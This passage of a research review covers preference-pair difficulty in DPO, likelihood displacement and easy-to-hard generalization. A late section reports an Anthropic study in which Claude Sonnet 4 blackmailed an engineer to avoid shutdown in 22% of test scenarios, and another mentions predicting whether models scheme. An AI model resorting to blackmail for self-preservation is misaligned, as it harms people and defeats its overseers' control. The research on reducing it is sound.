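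The model is identical to the reference at the start of training, so every gap is zero. Researchers can therefore identify hard pairs only with a model that has already had some preference training.

### What makes a pair hard?

Researchers use "hard" for pairs with at least three different properties:

- A model trained on other pairs has a high loss on this one.
- The two responses are almost equally good.
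- Annotators disagree about which response is better.

Annotators often disagree when two responses are nearly tied. The usual model of preferences, Bradley–Terry, assumes that people choose response A over response B with probability σ(reward of A − reward of B). If the rewards differ by 3, about 95% of annotators choose the better response, but if they differ by 0.2, only about 55% do. Annotators can also disagree for other reasons, for example because one wants a short answer and another wants detail.

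A pair can have a high loss even when the two responses differ greatly in quality, as happens when someone accidentally labels a terrible response as the preferred one.

### Dropping the hardest pairs

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured a preference pair's difficulty by its loss. They first checked whether difficulty is a stable property of a pair by training four models ten times each on different samples of the data. They recorded the step after which each of 300 test pairs kept an implicit reward gap above 0.4. The models learned the pairs in much the same order every time.

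Tracking every pair at every step would take too much computation for a whole dataset, so the researchers used a measure that needs less. They split the data in half, trained a model on each half and measured its loss on the other half. They did this with three different splits and averaged the three losses for each pair. These averages correlated at 0.92–0.93 with the order in which models learned the pairs.

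They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets. Every model did better without the hardest 40% of pairs in the smaller dataset or the hardest 50% in the larger one, UltraFeedback. The gain came mainly from leaving those pairs out, since the remaining pairs worked about as well in random order as in order of difficulty.

Their method, Selective DPO, trains on the easier half of UltraFeedback. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's responses to GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 requests. The length-controlled figures correct for the judge's tendency to prefer longer responses.

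| Training | Mistral 7B: win rate | Mistral 7B: length-controlled | Llama 3 8B: win rate | Llama 3 8B: length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 6.2% | 8.4% | 4.6% | 6.2% |
| DPO on all pairs | 12.5% | 15.1% | 15.5% | 18.2% |
| DPO, suspect labels flipped | 13.1% | 15.4% | 15.9% | 19.1% |
| Selective DPO | 28.9% | 27.1% | 25.3% | 24.9% |

Gao, Li and colleagues highlight gains of 9 to 16 points in win rate, without correcting for length. They acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to produce longer responses. With the correction, the gains are 12.0 and 6.7 points, which are still large.

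### Are the hardest pairs mislabelled or too difficult?

The hardest pairs do not seem to be mostly mislabelled. If they were, reversing their labels should make them useful, but when Gao, Li and colleagues reversed the hardest 40%, performance fell as before. Flipping only the labels that conflicted with a separate reward model's scores improved performance by less than a point.

This rules out most of the labels being wrong, but a sizeable minority could still have been. If a quarter were wrong, flipping every label would leave three-quarters wrong. The paper's examples suggest that errors were common among the very hardest pairs. In one of the three hardest, the task was to punctuate a short travel headline. The preferred response added a long description of the Inside Passage, while the rejected one just punctuated the headline.

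The examples also suggest that a pair may have a high held-out loss because it conflicts with the rest of the dataset, not because it demands more ability. In the three easiest pairs, the rejected response sounded like an excited toddler. In one of the hardest, the preferred response had a similar voice ("Oh my gosh!") and the rejected one was a plain, correct "Yes." A model trained on the rest of the data would have learned to avoid the toddler voice, so it would have a high loss on any pair where the preferred response used it.

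Gao, Li and colleagues favour the explanation that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. Their best evidence is that larger models could use more of the data. The best share of the data to use was about 64%, 71% and 81% for Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Pairs near the point where performance began to fall, including the sum of two very large numbers and a translation from Japanese into Filipino, also looked difficult but correctly labelled. Difficulty seems to depend partly on the model, because a ranking made with a 3-billion-parameter model helped a 7-billion-parameter model somewhat less than the larger model's own ranking did.

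Dropping hard pairs can weaken a model's skills. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Mistral scored 30.4% after DPO on all the data but 14.5% after Selective DPO. Some of the drop was due to format, because the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the scoring didn't accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought the score back up to 28.6%. The other three models changed much less, although Llama lost 6 points.

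### Keeping the hardest pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) recommend almost the opposite in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*. They used a Llama 3 model that had already been through preference training to compute the implicit reward gap for every pair, and kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps. They then trained a different model, Tulu 3 8B, on these pairs with DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

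| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Smallest-gap 10% | Selective DPO's choice of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.8% | 16.6% | 17.9% | 16.6% |
| Skywork | 18.1% | 19.6% | 20.6% | 17.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% | 16.7% |
| RLHFlow | 18.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% | 18.1% |

Ranking pairs from the smallest gap gives the same order as ranking them from the highest loss, because the loss is a decreasing function of the gap. So the difference in definitions, with one team measuring loss and the other measuring near-ties, doesn't explain the conflict. Qi and colleagues rank by the signed gap, which puts a gap of −5 ahead of a gap of zero. Their argument that small gaps give the largest updates assumes that no gap is negative. When some are, the method selects the pairs that the aligned model gets most wrong before it reaches any near-ties.

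The two teams compute the gap with different models. Gao, Li and colleagues use models trained on the other half of the same dataset, so a hard pair is one that training on the rest of the dataset doesn't prepare a model for. Qi and colleagues use a model that has already had preference training, so a hard pair is one that this earlier training didn't cover or that contradicts it. Such a pair could easily be typical of the new dataset and therefore worth learning from.

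The comparison is also unfair to Selective DPO, which Gao, Li and colleagues designed to keep about half the data. They had already found that keeping only a very small, very easy share gives poor results, but Qi and colleagues tested the method only at 10%. Qi and colleagues' description of the method, which mentions a reward model's uncertainty, also doesn't match the original.

Choosing pairs with small gaps beat choosing at random by only 0.9 to 1.3 points in the table, while Selective DPO beat ordinary DPO by 7 to 12 points. On Skywork, even training on a random 10% of the data worked better than training on the full dataset.

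One result from Qi and colleagues supports dropping the very hardest pairs. They trained reward models on parts of SHP, a set of 385,000 human comparisons. Training on the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps gave a score of 70.6% on a standard test, but training on the smallest 5% gave only 62.8%. That 5% still contained about 19,000 pairs, more than twice as many as gave good results on Skywork, so a shortage of data probably didn't cause the drop. The SHP pairs with the most negative gaps probably include many wrong labels. To settle this, researchers would need to train on equal numbers of pairs with strongly negative, near-zero and strongly positive gaps, all from one dataset.

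### How preference training can make good answers less likely

Part of the risk in hard pairs comes from DPO itself, because its loss depends only on the gap between how much the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses change, multiplied by β. With β at 0.1, if training raises the preferred response's log-probability by 5 and lowers the rejected one's by 15, the scaled gap is 0.1 × 20 = 2. If training instead lowers them by 5 and 25, the gap and the loss are the same, but the preferred response is now about 150 times less likely than before. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be better or worse.

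Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They found it even when training on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained a small model, OLMo 1B, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

A simplified version of their analysis explains why. A language model represents each word by a vector and scores the word by how much that vector overlaps with the model's internal state. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "Yes", (−1, 0) for "No" and (−1.5, −1) for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" shifts its internal state in the direction of the difference between their vectors, which is (0.5, 1). Each word's score then changes in proportion to its overlap with that direction, which is −0.5 for "No", −1.75 for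 "Never" and +0.5 for "Yes". "No" rises relative to "Never", as intended, but both scores fall while the score for "Yes" rises. This happens because the vectors for "No" and "Never" are so similar that lowering the score of "Never" also lowers the score of "No".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). It adds up the model's internal states over each response and compares the two sums:

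CHES = (sum for preferred) · (sum for rejected) − (length of the sum for preferred)²

A higher CHES score predicts a larger fall in the probability of the preferred response. When the researchers trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, ranking the groups by CHES score gave the same order as ranking them by the size of the fall. In the groups with the lowest scores, the preferred responses became more likely. Edit distance, which measures how many changes would turn one response into the other, did not predict the effect.

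The researchers used DPO to try to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse more unsafe requests. They sampled two responses to each request and used a judge to pick the better one. The model was already fairly cautious, so for more than 70% of the requests both responses were refusals. DPO lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead.

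These pairs were near-ties on a request the model already handled well, so in this report's terms the developer was training on known items. Training on two differently worded versions of "I don't know" might similarly risk making the model guess, although Razin and colleagues did not test this. They also point out that displacement is often harmless, because the probability can go to a response just as good as the preferred one.

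### Very unlikely responses carry a risk too

Choosing pairs whose responses differ greatly does not remove the problem. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a "squeezing effect" that occurs when training pushes down a response that is already unlikely. Suppose the model gives four possible words probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and an update pushes down the last one. Because probabilities add up to 1, the update raises the score of every other word in proportion to its current probability. A fairly large update that raises the top word's score by 1.4 changes the probabilities to about 87%, 9%, 3% and almost zero. The top word gains 17 percentage points, mostly from the second and third words, because the rejected word had only one point to lose.

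If the preferred answer was the 20% word, it has lost more than half its probability. In this one-word case, an equal upward push on that word would cancel the effect. In full responses, the upward and downward pushes mostly fall at different points, so they cancel less.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the squeezing effect strengthens as training continues, because the rejected response keeps getting less likely. Eventually only the model's most likely response gains probability, while preferred and unseen responses both lose it. A comparison can therefore be too clear. In models that also process images, *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) found squeezing precisely when the rejected response was an "easy negative", which the model would hardly ever have produced.

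*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) found the same decline in code, where DPO lowered the probability of preferred responses and SFT did not. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) found that 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three. A modified loss that pushes a response's probability back up more strongly the further it has fallen cut this share to 4.21%.

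A simpler remedy is to add an SFT term that directly rewards the preferred response. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the decline was largely absent with such a term, but it includes no otherwise identical run without one. In the refusal experiment, an SFT term prevented the fall in refusals, but choosing more distinct pairs raised refusals further.

The remedy matters most when only a few responses are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, and suggests that displacement contributes because there are few other correct answers to receive the lost probability. But removing the downward push altogether would probably be a mistake, because *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) found signs that it helps DPO generalise better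 than SFT.

### Which pairs are worth labelling?

The studies above select from pairs that already have labels. In active learning, the developer chooses which pairs to send to a judge, usually because expert labels are expensive.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for labeling near-ties when the goal is a reward model that ranks every pair correctly. Suppose the current estimate of the reward difference is 2 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range is above zero, so the developer already knows which response is better. The second range includes zero, so it makes sense to label that pair next.

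The number of labels a pair needs grows quickly as the difference shrinks. The uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of labels, and it has to become smaller than the reward difference, so

labels needed ∝ 1 / (reward difference)²

Halving the difference quadruples the number of labels needed. The analysis assumes that preferences follow a model like Bradley–Terry and that the reward is a linear function of known features of the responses.

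Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, got the best results from large differences. Their system works in rounds:

1. Thirty open models answer each prompt.
2. A set of small reward models predicts the quality of each answer, and their disagreement gives the uncertainty of the prediction.
3. A selection rule picks two of the answers.
4. A large language model scores both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the higher average wins.
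5. The reward models train on the new comparisons before the next round.

The researchers then used each finished dataset to train Tulu 3 8B with DPO and to train a separate reward model. The table shows gains in percentage points over the starting model. The average covers mathematics, instruction following, TruthfulQA (which tests for common misconceptions) and AlpacaEval 2.

| How the system picks the two answers | Average of four tests | TruthfulQA | Reward model test |
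|---|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.6 | +5.6 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | +1.6 | +1.8 | +29.7 |
| Two answers that are probably among the best | +2.3 | +1.3 | +22.4 |
| Probably the best and probably the worst (DRTS) | +12.7 | +14.3 | +31.2 |
| Largest plausible difference (DeltaUCB) | +12.0 | +13.7 | +33.9 |
| Always Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, no judge | +13.7 | +13.0 | +10.0 |

Training on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons with large predicted differences gave better results than training on 60,000 random ones. Much of the gain in the average score came from AlpacaEval 2. Both rules also beat random pairs on mathematics, but only DRTS beat them on instruction following. This approach reduces the number of labels needed but not the computation, since all thirty models still have to generate answers.

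### Why both can be right

The two studies have different goals. Zhao and Jun want to order every pair correctly, including pairs of almost equal quality, and a pair whose order is already clear can't help with that. A developer training a model to write responses mostly needs it to write good ones rather than bad ones, and may not care which of two good responses is slightly better.

Label noise also matters more in DPO. When the true rewards differ by only 0.2, a single label is wrong 45% of the time. A reward model can average out such errors if it sees enough labels on similar pairs, and the theory allows as many labels as that requires. ActiveUltraFeedback collects one comparison per prompt, and DPO then pushes the model away from whichever response lost. If both responses were good, that push is useless at best, and displacement may make it harmful.

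In Melikidze and colleagues' tests, though, large differences were also best for the reward model. Choosing the most uncertain comparison beat random choice by 1.9 points, just under the 2 points the researchers count as significant. That rule doesn't specifically select near-ties, so it doesn't directly test the theory. Near-ties may also matter less on a general benchmark than in the pool of pairs Zhao and Jun want to rank.

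A pair with a large difference in quality can also have a high loss. When Gao, Li and colleagues scored pairs with a reward model and with GPT-4, the score differences for easy, medium and difficult pairs overlapped heavily. A developer who asks for clear differences in quality may therefore still need to remove pairs with a high held-out loss.

### Is active selection better than random choice?

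*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection of training pairs in online DPO, where the model being trained writes the candidate responses. At each step, the active method picked the prompts on which the model was least certain of its wording, then the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward. It therefore combined uncertain prompts with clear comparisons.

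Active selection gave no consistent gain in win rate across four models, several judges and three tasks (harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions). Each cycle of labelling and updating also took about 20 times as long.

Active selection did help one fragile model, Gemma 2B. When it trained on random pairs for harmlessness, its average score on seven standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. The standard deviations were 15.9 and 14.1 points, which suggests a few runs collapsed while the others were fine. With active selection, the score changed by less than half a point with either judge. The stronger models showed much smaller differences.

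These results may not apply to larger models or other selection methods, because Oh and colleagues tested only one active method on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Where the candidate answers came from probably explains much of the contrast with ActiveUltraFeedback. Thirty models of very different sizes produce both excellent and terrible answers to the same prompt, so a selection rule has a wide range to choose from. One model's own samples are more alike, and random pairs of them already suit the model.

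Active selection can also do better than random selection on questions with a correct answer. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) compared selection rules over four rounds of training on GSM8K. One model's accuracy rose from 23.5% to 34.6% with random pairs, and to 39.4% with a rule that combined uncertainty about the prompt with certainty about the preference.

The paper's own method, COACT, reached 43.6%. It treats the model's most common answer as the preferred one and asks for outside labels when the samples disagree, or when they agree on a problem unlike those the model is known to have solved. The second case is meant to catch errors the model makes consistently, which ordinary uncertainty sampling would miss. But on MATH, a harder set, COACT was at 8.5% after the first round, below random choice at 11.4%, which was about level with the other rules.

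### Win rate is not honesty

A win rate measures how often a judge prefers a model's responses, and it can rise while the model gets worse. With a weak judge, some of Oh and colleagues' models won more than 90% of comparisons against their starting versions while losing over 10 points on standard benchmarks. Even with a good judge, a win rate doesn't show whether the model admits what it doesn't know or how well its confidence matches its accuracy.

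The selection studies provide a little evidence on truthfulness. In ActiveUltraFeedback, training on pairs with large predicted differences raised TruthfulQA scores by about 14 points, compared with 5.6 for random pairs. The judge scored truthfulness and honesty along with helpfulness, which may have contributed. Compared with DPO on all the data, Selective DPO raised the TruthfulQA score of Qwen2.5 7B by 2.9 points but lowered those of the other three models by 1.2 to 2.3. Training Mistral on 60% of the pairs instead of 50% brought its score to 4.1 points above ordinary DPO. TruthfulQA covers only familiar misconceptions, so a model could do well on it and still invent details about obscure people.

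None of these selection studies includes calibration or abstention in its main comparisons. Gao, Li and colleagues suggest that Selective DPO reduces hallucination, citing in part the higher probabilities that the trained model assigned to its own responses. Those probabilities show greater confidence, but without a measure of accuracy, they could equally indicate overconfidence. Squeezing is a reason for concern because it concentrates probability on the model's most probable response, whether or not that response is correct.

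The closest evidence on hallucination comes from the FLAME pilot study, which did not filter pairs by difficulty. DPO made biographies less accurate when the preferred text was based on documents, and more accurate when the model had written both responses. The preferred response was generally more accurate in both cases, so it mattered not only that one response was clearly better, but also whether the model could have produced that response from what it knew.

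The judges' standard also matters. If judges consistently prefer a confident guess to "I don't know", the comparison is clear, and selecting for clear comparisons will teach the model to guess.

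## Does what is learned on easy items carry over to hard ones?

A comparison trains a model correctly only if the judge can tell which response is better, and on the hardest tasks even experts often can't. Hase, Bansal and colleagues note in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) that people with a PhD or studying for one get as many as 40% of some specialised physics questions wrong. Developers can label easier cases more cheaply and with fewer mistakes. If training on those cases also made a model better at hard ones, developers could train it for work they can't check themselves.

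*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) lists this as one of two ways to train an agent for such work. The other is to break a task into parts that people can check. In the paper's example, a model learns to predict the results of alignment experiments, in the hope that it will also predict whether a deployed model will scheme (secretly pursue goals of its own).

Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. It concerns which items a model trains on, rather than the order in which a curriculum presents them.

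### Early work on difficulty and order

In 2009, Bengio and colleagues proposed curriculum learning, which presents training examples in order of difficulty, usually from easy to hard. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) tested this by training more than 25,000 image classifiers. Ordering the examples did not help in standard training, but an easy-to-hard order helped when training time was short or many labels were wrong.

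*Dataset Cartography* (2020) studied which training examples help, regardless of their order. For each example, it computed the mean and standard deviation, across training epochs, of the probability the model gave to the correct label. Training on examples whose probability varied a lot, which the paper calls ambiguous, helped most on unfamiliar data. Examples with a steadily high probability helped the model start learning, and those with a steadily low one were often mislabelled. The ambiguous examples resemble uncertain items, although their variability was measured across training epochs rather than by repeated sampling.

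### Results in favour of easy data

Hase and colleagues sorted questions from four datasets by measures such as school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps. They gave the base model Llama 2 70B either easy or hard examples and tested it only on hard questions. In most experiments the examples were eight or ten solved questions in the prompt. In others, the researchers used 160 questions to fine-tune the model or to train a small classifier on its activations. They scored the result as

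supervision gap recovered = (accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none)

Suppose the model gets 50% of the hard questions right with no examples, 58% with easy ones and 60% with hard ones. Easy examples have recovered 8 of the 10 percentage points, or 80% of the gap.

With solved easy questions in the prompt, models recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. High-school science examples worked as well as college ones on college questions. When hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, spending the same budget on easy labels usually gave higher accuracy on hard questions. But the benefit shrank as the examples became much easier than the test questions. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%.

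Hase and colleagues think the examples mostly drew out knowledge the model already had. They are probably right, since ten solved questions can hardly teach college chemistry. If so, we can learn little from the result about hard items that a model fails because it lacks the skill.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a process reward model to score the steps of solutions to easy problems, which were levels 1–3 of the five in MATH, a set of competition problems. They reasoned that judging a solution is easier than producing one, so the ability to judge might carry over better to hard problems. The researchers then used the reward model to score a 7-billion-parameter model's attempts during further training. The table gives accuracy in percent. PPO is a reinforcement learning method, and iterative DPO repeats DPO on the model's own answers.

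| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, easy problems | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| SFT, all problems | 51.7 | 13.7 | 31.4 |
| PPO, easy problems, no evaluator | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| PPO, all problems, with evaluator | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| Iterative DPO, easy problems, with evaluator | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| Iterative DPO, all problems, with evaluator | 49.6 | 10.7 | 29.2 |

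Sun and colleagues emphasise the 34.0% accuracy, which beat the 33.0% of the best earlier model trained on every level, but nearly all of the improvement was on easy problems. On hard problems, the best methods scored 1.1 points above a model given SFT on easy problems, or about three more correct answers out of about 260. When iterative DPO training also included hard problems, with answers scored only by the evaluator, accuracy on those problems fell by 5.3 points.

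The evaluator was more useful for choosing among finished answers. An evaluator trained only on introductory coding problems picked the program it rated highest from 16 written by Code Llama 34B. The chosen programs solved 10.7% of interview-level problems, compared with 6.0% for Code Llama's single most likely program. Some of the evaluator's ability to judge programs carried over to harder problems, but it seems to have been too weak to train on safely.

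### Why a later study disagreed

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found that training carries over only a short distance. They measured difficulty by how well models do, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty, chosen to fit the observed results as well as possible:

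chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Kordi and colleagues estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets, using the published results of more than 4,000 models on each. On their scale, a model whose ability is one unit above a question's difficulty has a 73% chance of answering it correctly, and a model one unit below has a 27% chance. They split each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one group at a time and tested it on the other nine.

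Models improved most on questions similar in difficulty to those they were trained on. The gains shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and sometimes the model did worse than with no training. After training on the easiest questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test, Qwen2.5 14B improved on other easy questions but quickly got worse on those from about the middle of the difficulty range upward. Training on the hardest BBH reasoning tasks made it worse on easy ones.

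The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they use different baselines. Hase and colleagues compare training on easy data with training on hard data, while Kordi and colleagues compare it with no training. Suppose a model gets 60% of hard questions right before training and 61% after training on either kind. By the first method, easy data achieves 100% of the gain from hard data. By the second, it adds one point. Something like this may have happened on the ARC science questions, where Hase and colleagues found easy and hard examples equally good, and Kordi and colleagues found that training on any difficulty group changed almost nothing.

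The studies also use different measures of difficulty. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures barely track which questions are hard for models. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. A set of questions that people find easy may therefore include many that are hard for models, which would make it closer to a mixture of easy and hard questions. This can't explain the whole disagreement, because Hase and colleagues also got good results with a measure based on models' losses. Human difficulty is more relevant to oversight, where the aim is to avoid labelling cases that people find hard. Model difficulty matters more for predicting what the model will learn.

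Another difference is in the training. Kordi and colleagues updated all the weights for five epochs on as few as 76 questions, whereas Hase and colleagues mostly changed only the prompt. Some of the losses may be damage from SFT that has little to do with difficulty. The groups are also small (117 questions each for ARC), so a change of a few points could be due to chance.

Hard data seems especially risky in SFT. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that processes both images and text, on the hard examples in ImageNet, a photo collection. Accuracy rose by 7.08% on similar photos but fell by 14.07% on ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object in drawings and other artwork. Training on examples of medium difficulty improved accuracy on the similar photos without lowering it on ImageNet-R, much as *Dataset Cartography* would predict.

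### Reinforcement learning carries over further

In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on small planning problems improved results on larger ones with every method except plain SFT, and GRPO did best. But when the same procedure appeared in a different form, training had almost no effect or made results worse. A model can therefore handle a harder version of a task and still fail on an equally hard version that looks different.

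Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, tested whether training on easier problems carries over to harder ones and whether the order of training matters. They used generated problems whose difficulty they could set exactly. In one kind of word problem, each step depends on the one before, while another kind requires the model to combine many quantities at once. They trained models with GRPO on problems with up to 5 steps or 10 quantities, then tested them on longer ones. One group of models saw the difficulty levels in random order and another saw them from easy to hard, with the same number of updates. The table gives accuracy in percent on the longest problems.

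| Model | 11–18 steps: before training | Random order | Easy to hard | 16–19 quantities: before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3 | 27 | 28 | 0 | 53 | 52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44 | 87 | 87 | 10 | 87 | 85 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20 | 28 | 30 | 51 | 59 | 58 |

Much of what the models learned carried over to longer problems, especially for the Llama models, but the order of the training problems made no difference. Hard-to-easy and mixed schedules gave similar results, and results on logic puzzles were also similar. With SFT, some models did worse on long problems than before training.

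These tasks make transfer easier because a long problem uses the same rules as a short one, only more often. Mordig and colleagues also used small models and fixed schedules, so the results might differ with larger models or with schedules that adapt to the model.

### When the order of training does matter

Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, got less uniform results. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct with GRPO on Blocksworld (planning how to restack blocks), Countdown (combining numbers to reach a target) and MATH. The strict curriculum finished each difficulty level before starting the next. The gradual schedules mixed levels throughout but increased the share of harder problems over time. The table gives percent accuracy on the hard level.

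| Schedule | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced random mix | 26.3 | 18.1 | 46.3 |
| Strict easy to hard | 5.8 | 31.5 | 46.7 |
| Gradual, fast shift with much mixing | 32.9 | 18.9 | 47.9 |
| Gradual, medium | 10.5 | 41.0 | 48.7 |
| Gradual, slow shift with little mixing | 2.0 | 17.1 | 46.7 |

The strict order lost badly on Blocksworld, won on Countdown and tied on MATH. With Llama 3.2 3B, it lost on Countdown as well, by 11.2% to 47.9%. Parashar and colleagues recommend the gradual schedule, but their main comparison reports the best of its three settings for each task. The setting that did best on Countdown did much worse than a random mix on Blocksworld. Only the fast shift was at least slightly better than the random mix on all three, and it also spends more of the training on hard items. Its advantage may therefore come from the selection of items as much as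 from their order. (The paper also gives 21.1% for the balanced mix on Blocksworld in other tables.)

Other comparisons are similarly mixed:

- *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) found that an easy-to-hard order favoured hard problems and the reverse order favoured easy ones, while a uniform mix was best overall.
- *RAG-RL* (2025) found no consistent effect of order when models answered questions from retrieved documents.
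- *Ladders of Thought* (2026) found that easy-to-hard beat random order and that hard-to-easy was worst.
- Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, tried five measures of difficulty on three models. The better direction depended on both the model and the task.

The first and last of these fit a simple explanation, that the model does best on whatever it was trained on most recently. A model trained on a strict curriculum may forget the early levels. Parashar and colleagues saw this on Blocksworld, where the model scored 46% on the simplest problems after training in strict order, compared with 98% after training on the random mix.

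Curricula appear to matter more in theory than in practice. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) proves that, in a simplified reasoning task, a curriculum reduces the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial. It does so because the model doesn't have to start on problems where correct answers are too rare to learn from. In practice, a random mix that contains easy items also avoids this problem. When Parashar and colleagues trained a model only on hard Blocksworld problems, it never solved one, but adding easier levels in random order was enough for it to start learning. Order therefore seems to matter much less than whether the mix includes items the model can sometimes solve. Similarly, in Selective DPO, leaving out the hardest preference pairs helped, but sorting the rest did not.

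### How hard should the training items be?

*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) ranked items by how often the base model failed on them. Training on the hardest 10% with GRPO produced gains of up to 47%, compared with 3–15% for easy items, and only the models trained on hard items improved meaningfully on AIME 2025. By contrast, *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on MATH levels 1–3 got 29.0% of level 4 problems right, compared with 24.9% after training on all five levels.

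The word "hard" covers different classes of item here. Pikus and colleagues attribute their result to hard items that kept producing a mix of successes and failures, so many of them were uncertain items. MATH levels are human labels, and a small model probably fails many level 5 problems every time, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) supports this reading. In three repeated runs, moving from medium to moderately harder items improved the final model, while moving to even harder ones made it worse each time.

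POPE's mixtures were a partial exception, since adding easy problems slowed progress on the hard ones in training but helped on a new contest. A range of difficulties still looks like the safest choice for a developer who cares about new problems. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) also found that training on a varied set generally worked better than training on very easy or very hard problems. It studied on-policy distillation, where a stronger model guides a weaker one on the weaker model's own answers.

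These tests mainly measured accuracy, so they don't establish whether calibration carries over. Jia and colleagues found that ordering items by the model's own uncertainty changed its confidence, but a change in confidence may or may not improve calibration.

### Does good behaviour carry over too?

In alignment, the items people can label best may be unlike the cases that matter most. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using scenarios that offer the model an unethical way to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option in 22% of them.

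The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, which lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. They then told the model to think about ethics when writing its training answers, and removed that instruction before training. The new answers explained why the bad option was wrong, and the rate fell to about 3%, or 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on such scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

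Training carried over further with another dataset, in which the assistant advises users who face ethical dilemmas but never faces one itself. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well on the original test as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test, and the resulting model did better in the audits.

Kutasov and colleagues did not sort these items by difficulty, so this isn't a test of easy-to-hard generalization. Giving advice may be easier than resisting temptation, but it is also a different task. The quality of the answers mattered more than the choice of questions. In the last step of producing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, training on the same kind of questions left the rate at 19%, hardly better than no training.

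What a model learned before alignment fine-tuning also matters. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different specifications of how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values. If the same examples can produce different values, labelling easy cases correctly isn't enough to determine what a model will do in hard ones.

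Kutasov and colleagues also found that documents taught a model the contents of the constitution better than questions and answers did, on tests of recall and hallucination. They suggest that an assistant trained to answer questions about things it hasn't learned may learn to make things up, which is close to Schulman's explanation of why training on unknown facts causes hallucination.

Abstention offers more direct evidence on difficulty, and it shows that a model can learn the wrong lesson from easy items. For example, when Gao and colleagues trained a model with KARL on easy questions alone, it almost never abstained on ordinary ones.

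*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports training Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct on GSM8K with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and a penalty for a wrong answer that varied between runs. The model began with 70.1% accuracy when it answered, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the penalty was below 2.34 points. The model kept answering when the penalty was a quarter of that limit, and stopped altogether within 80 steps when it was four times the limit. At 1.25 times the limit it also kept answering, because its accuracy rose within 40 steps above the roughly 75% needed to break even.

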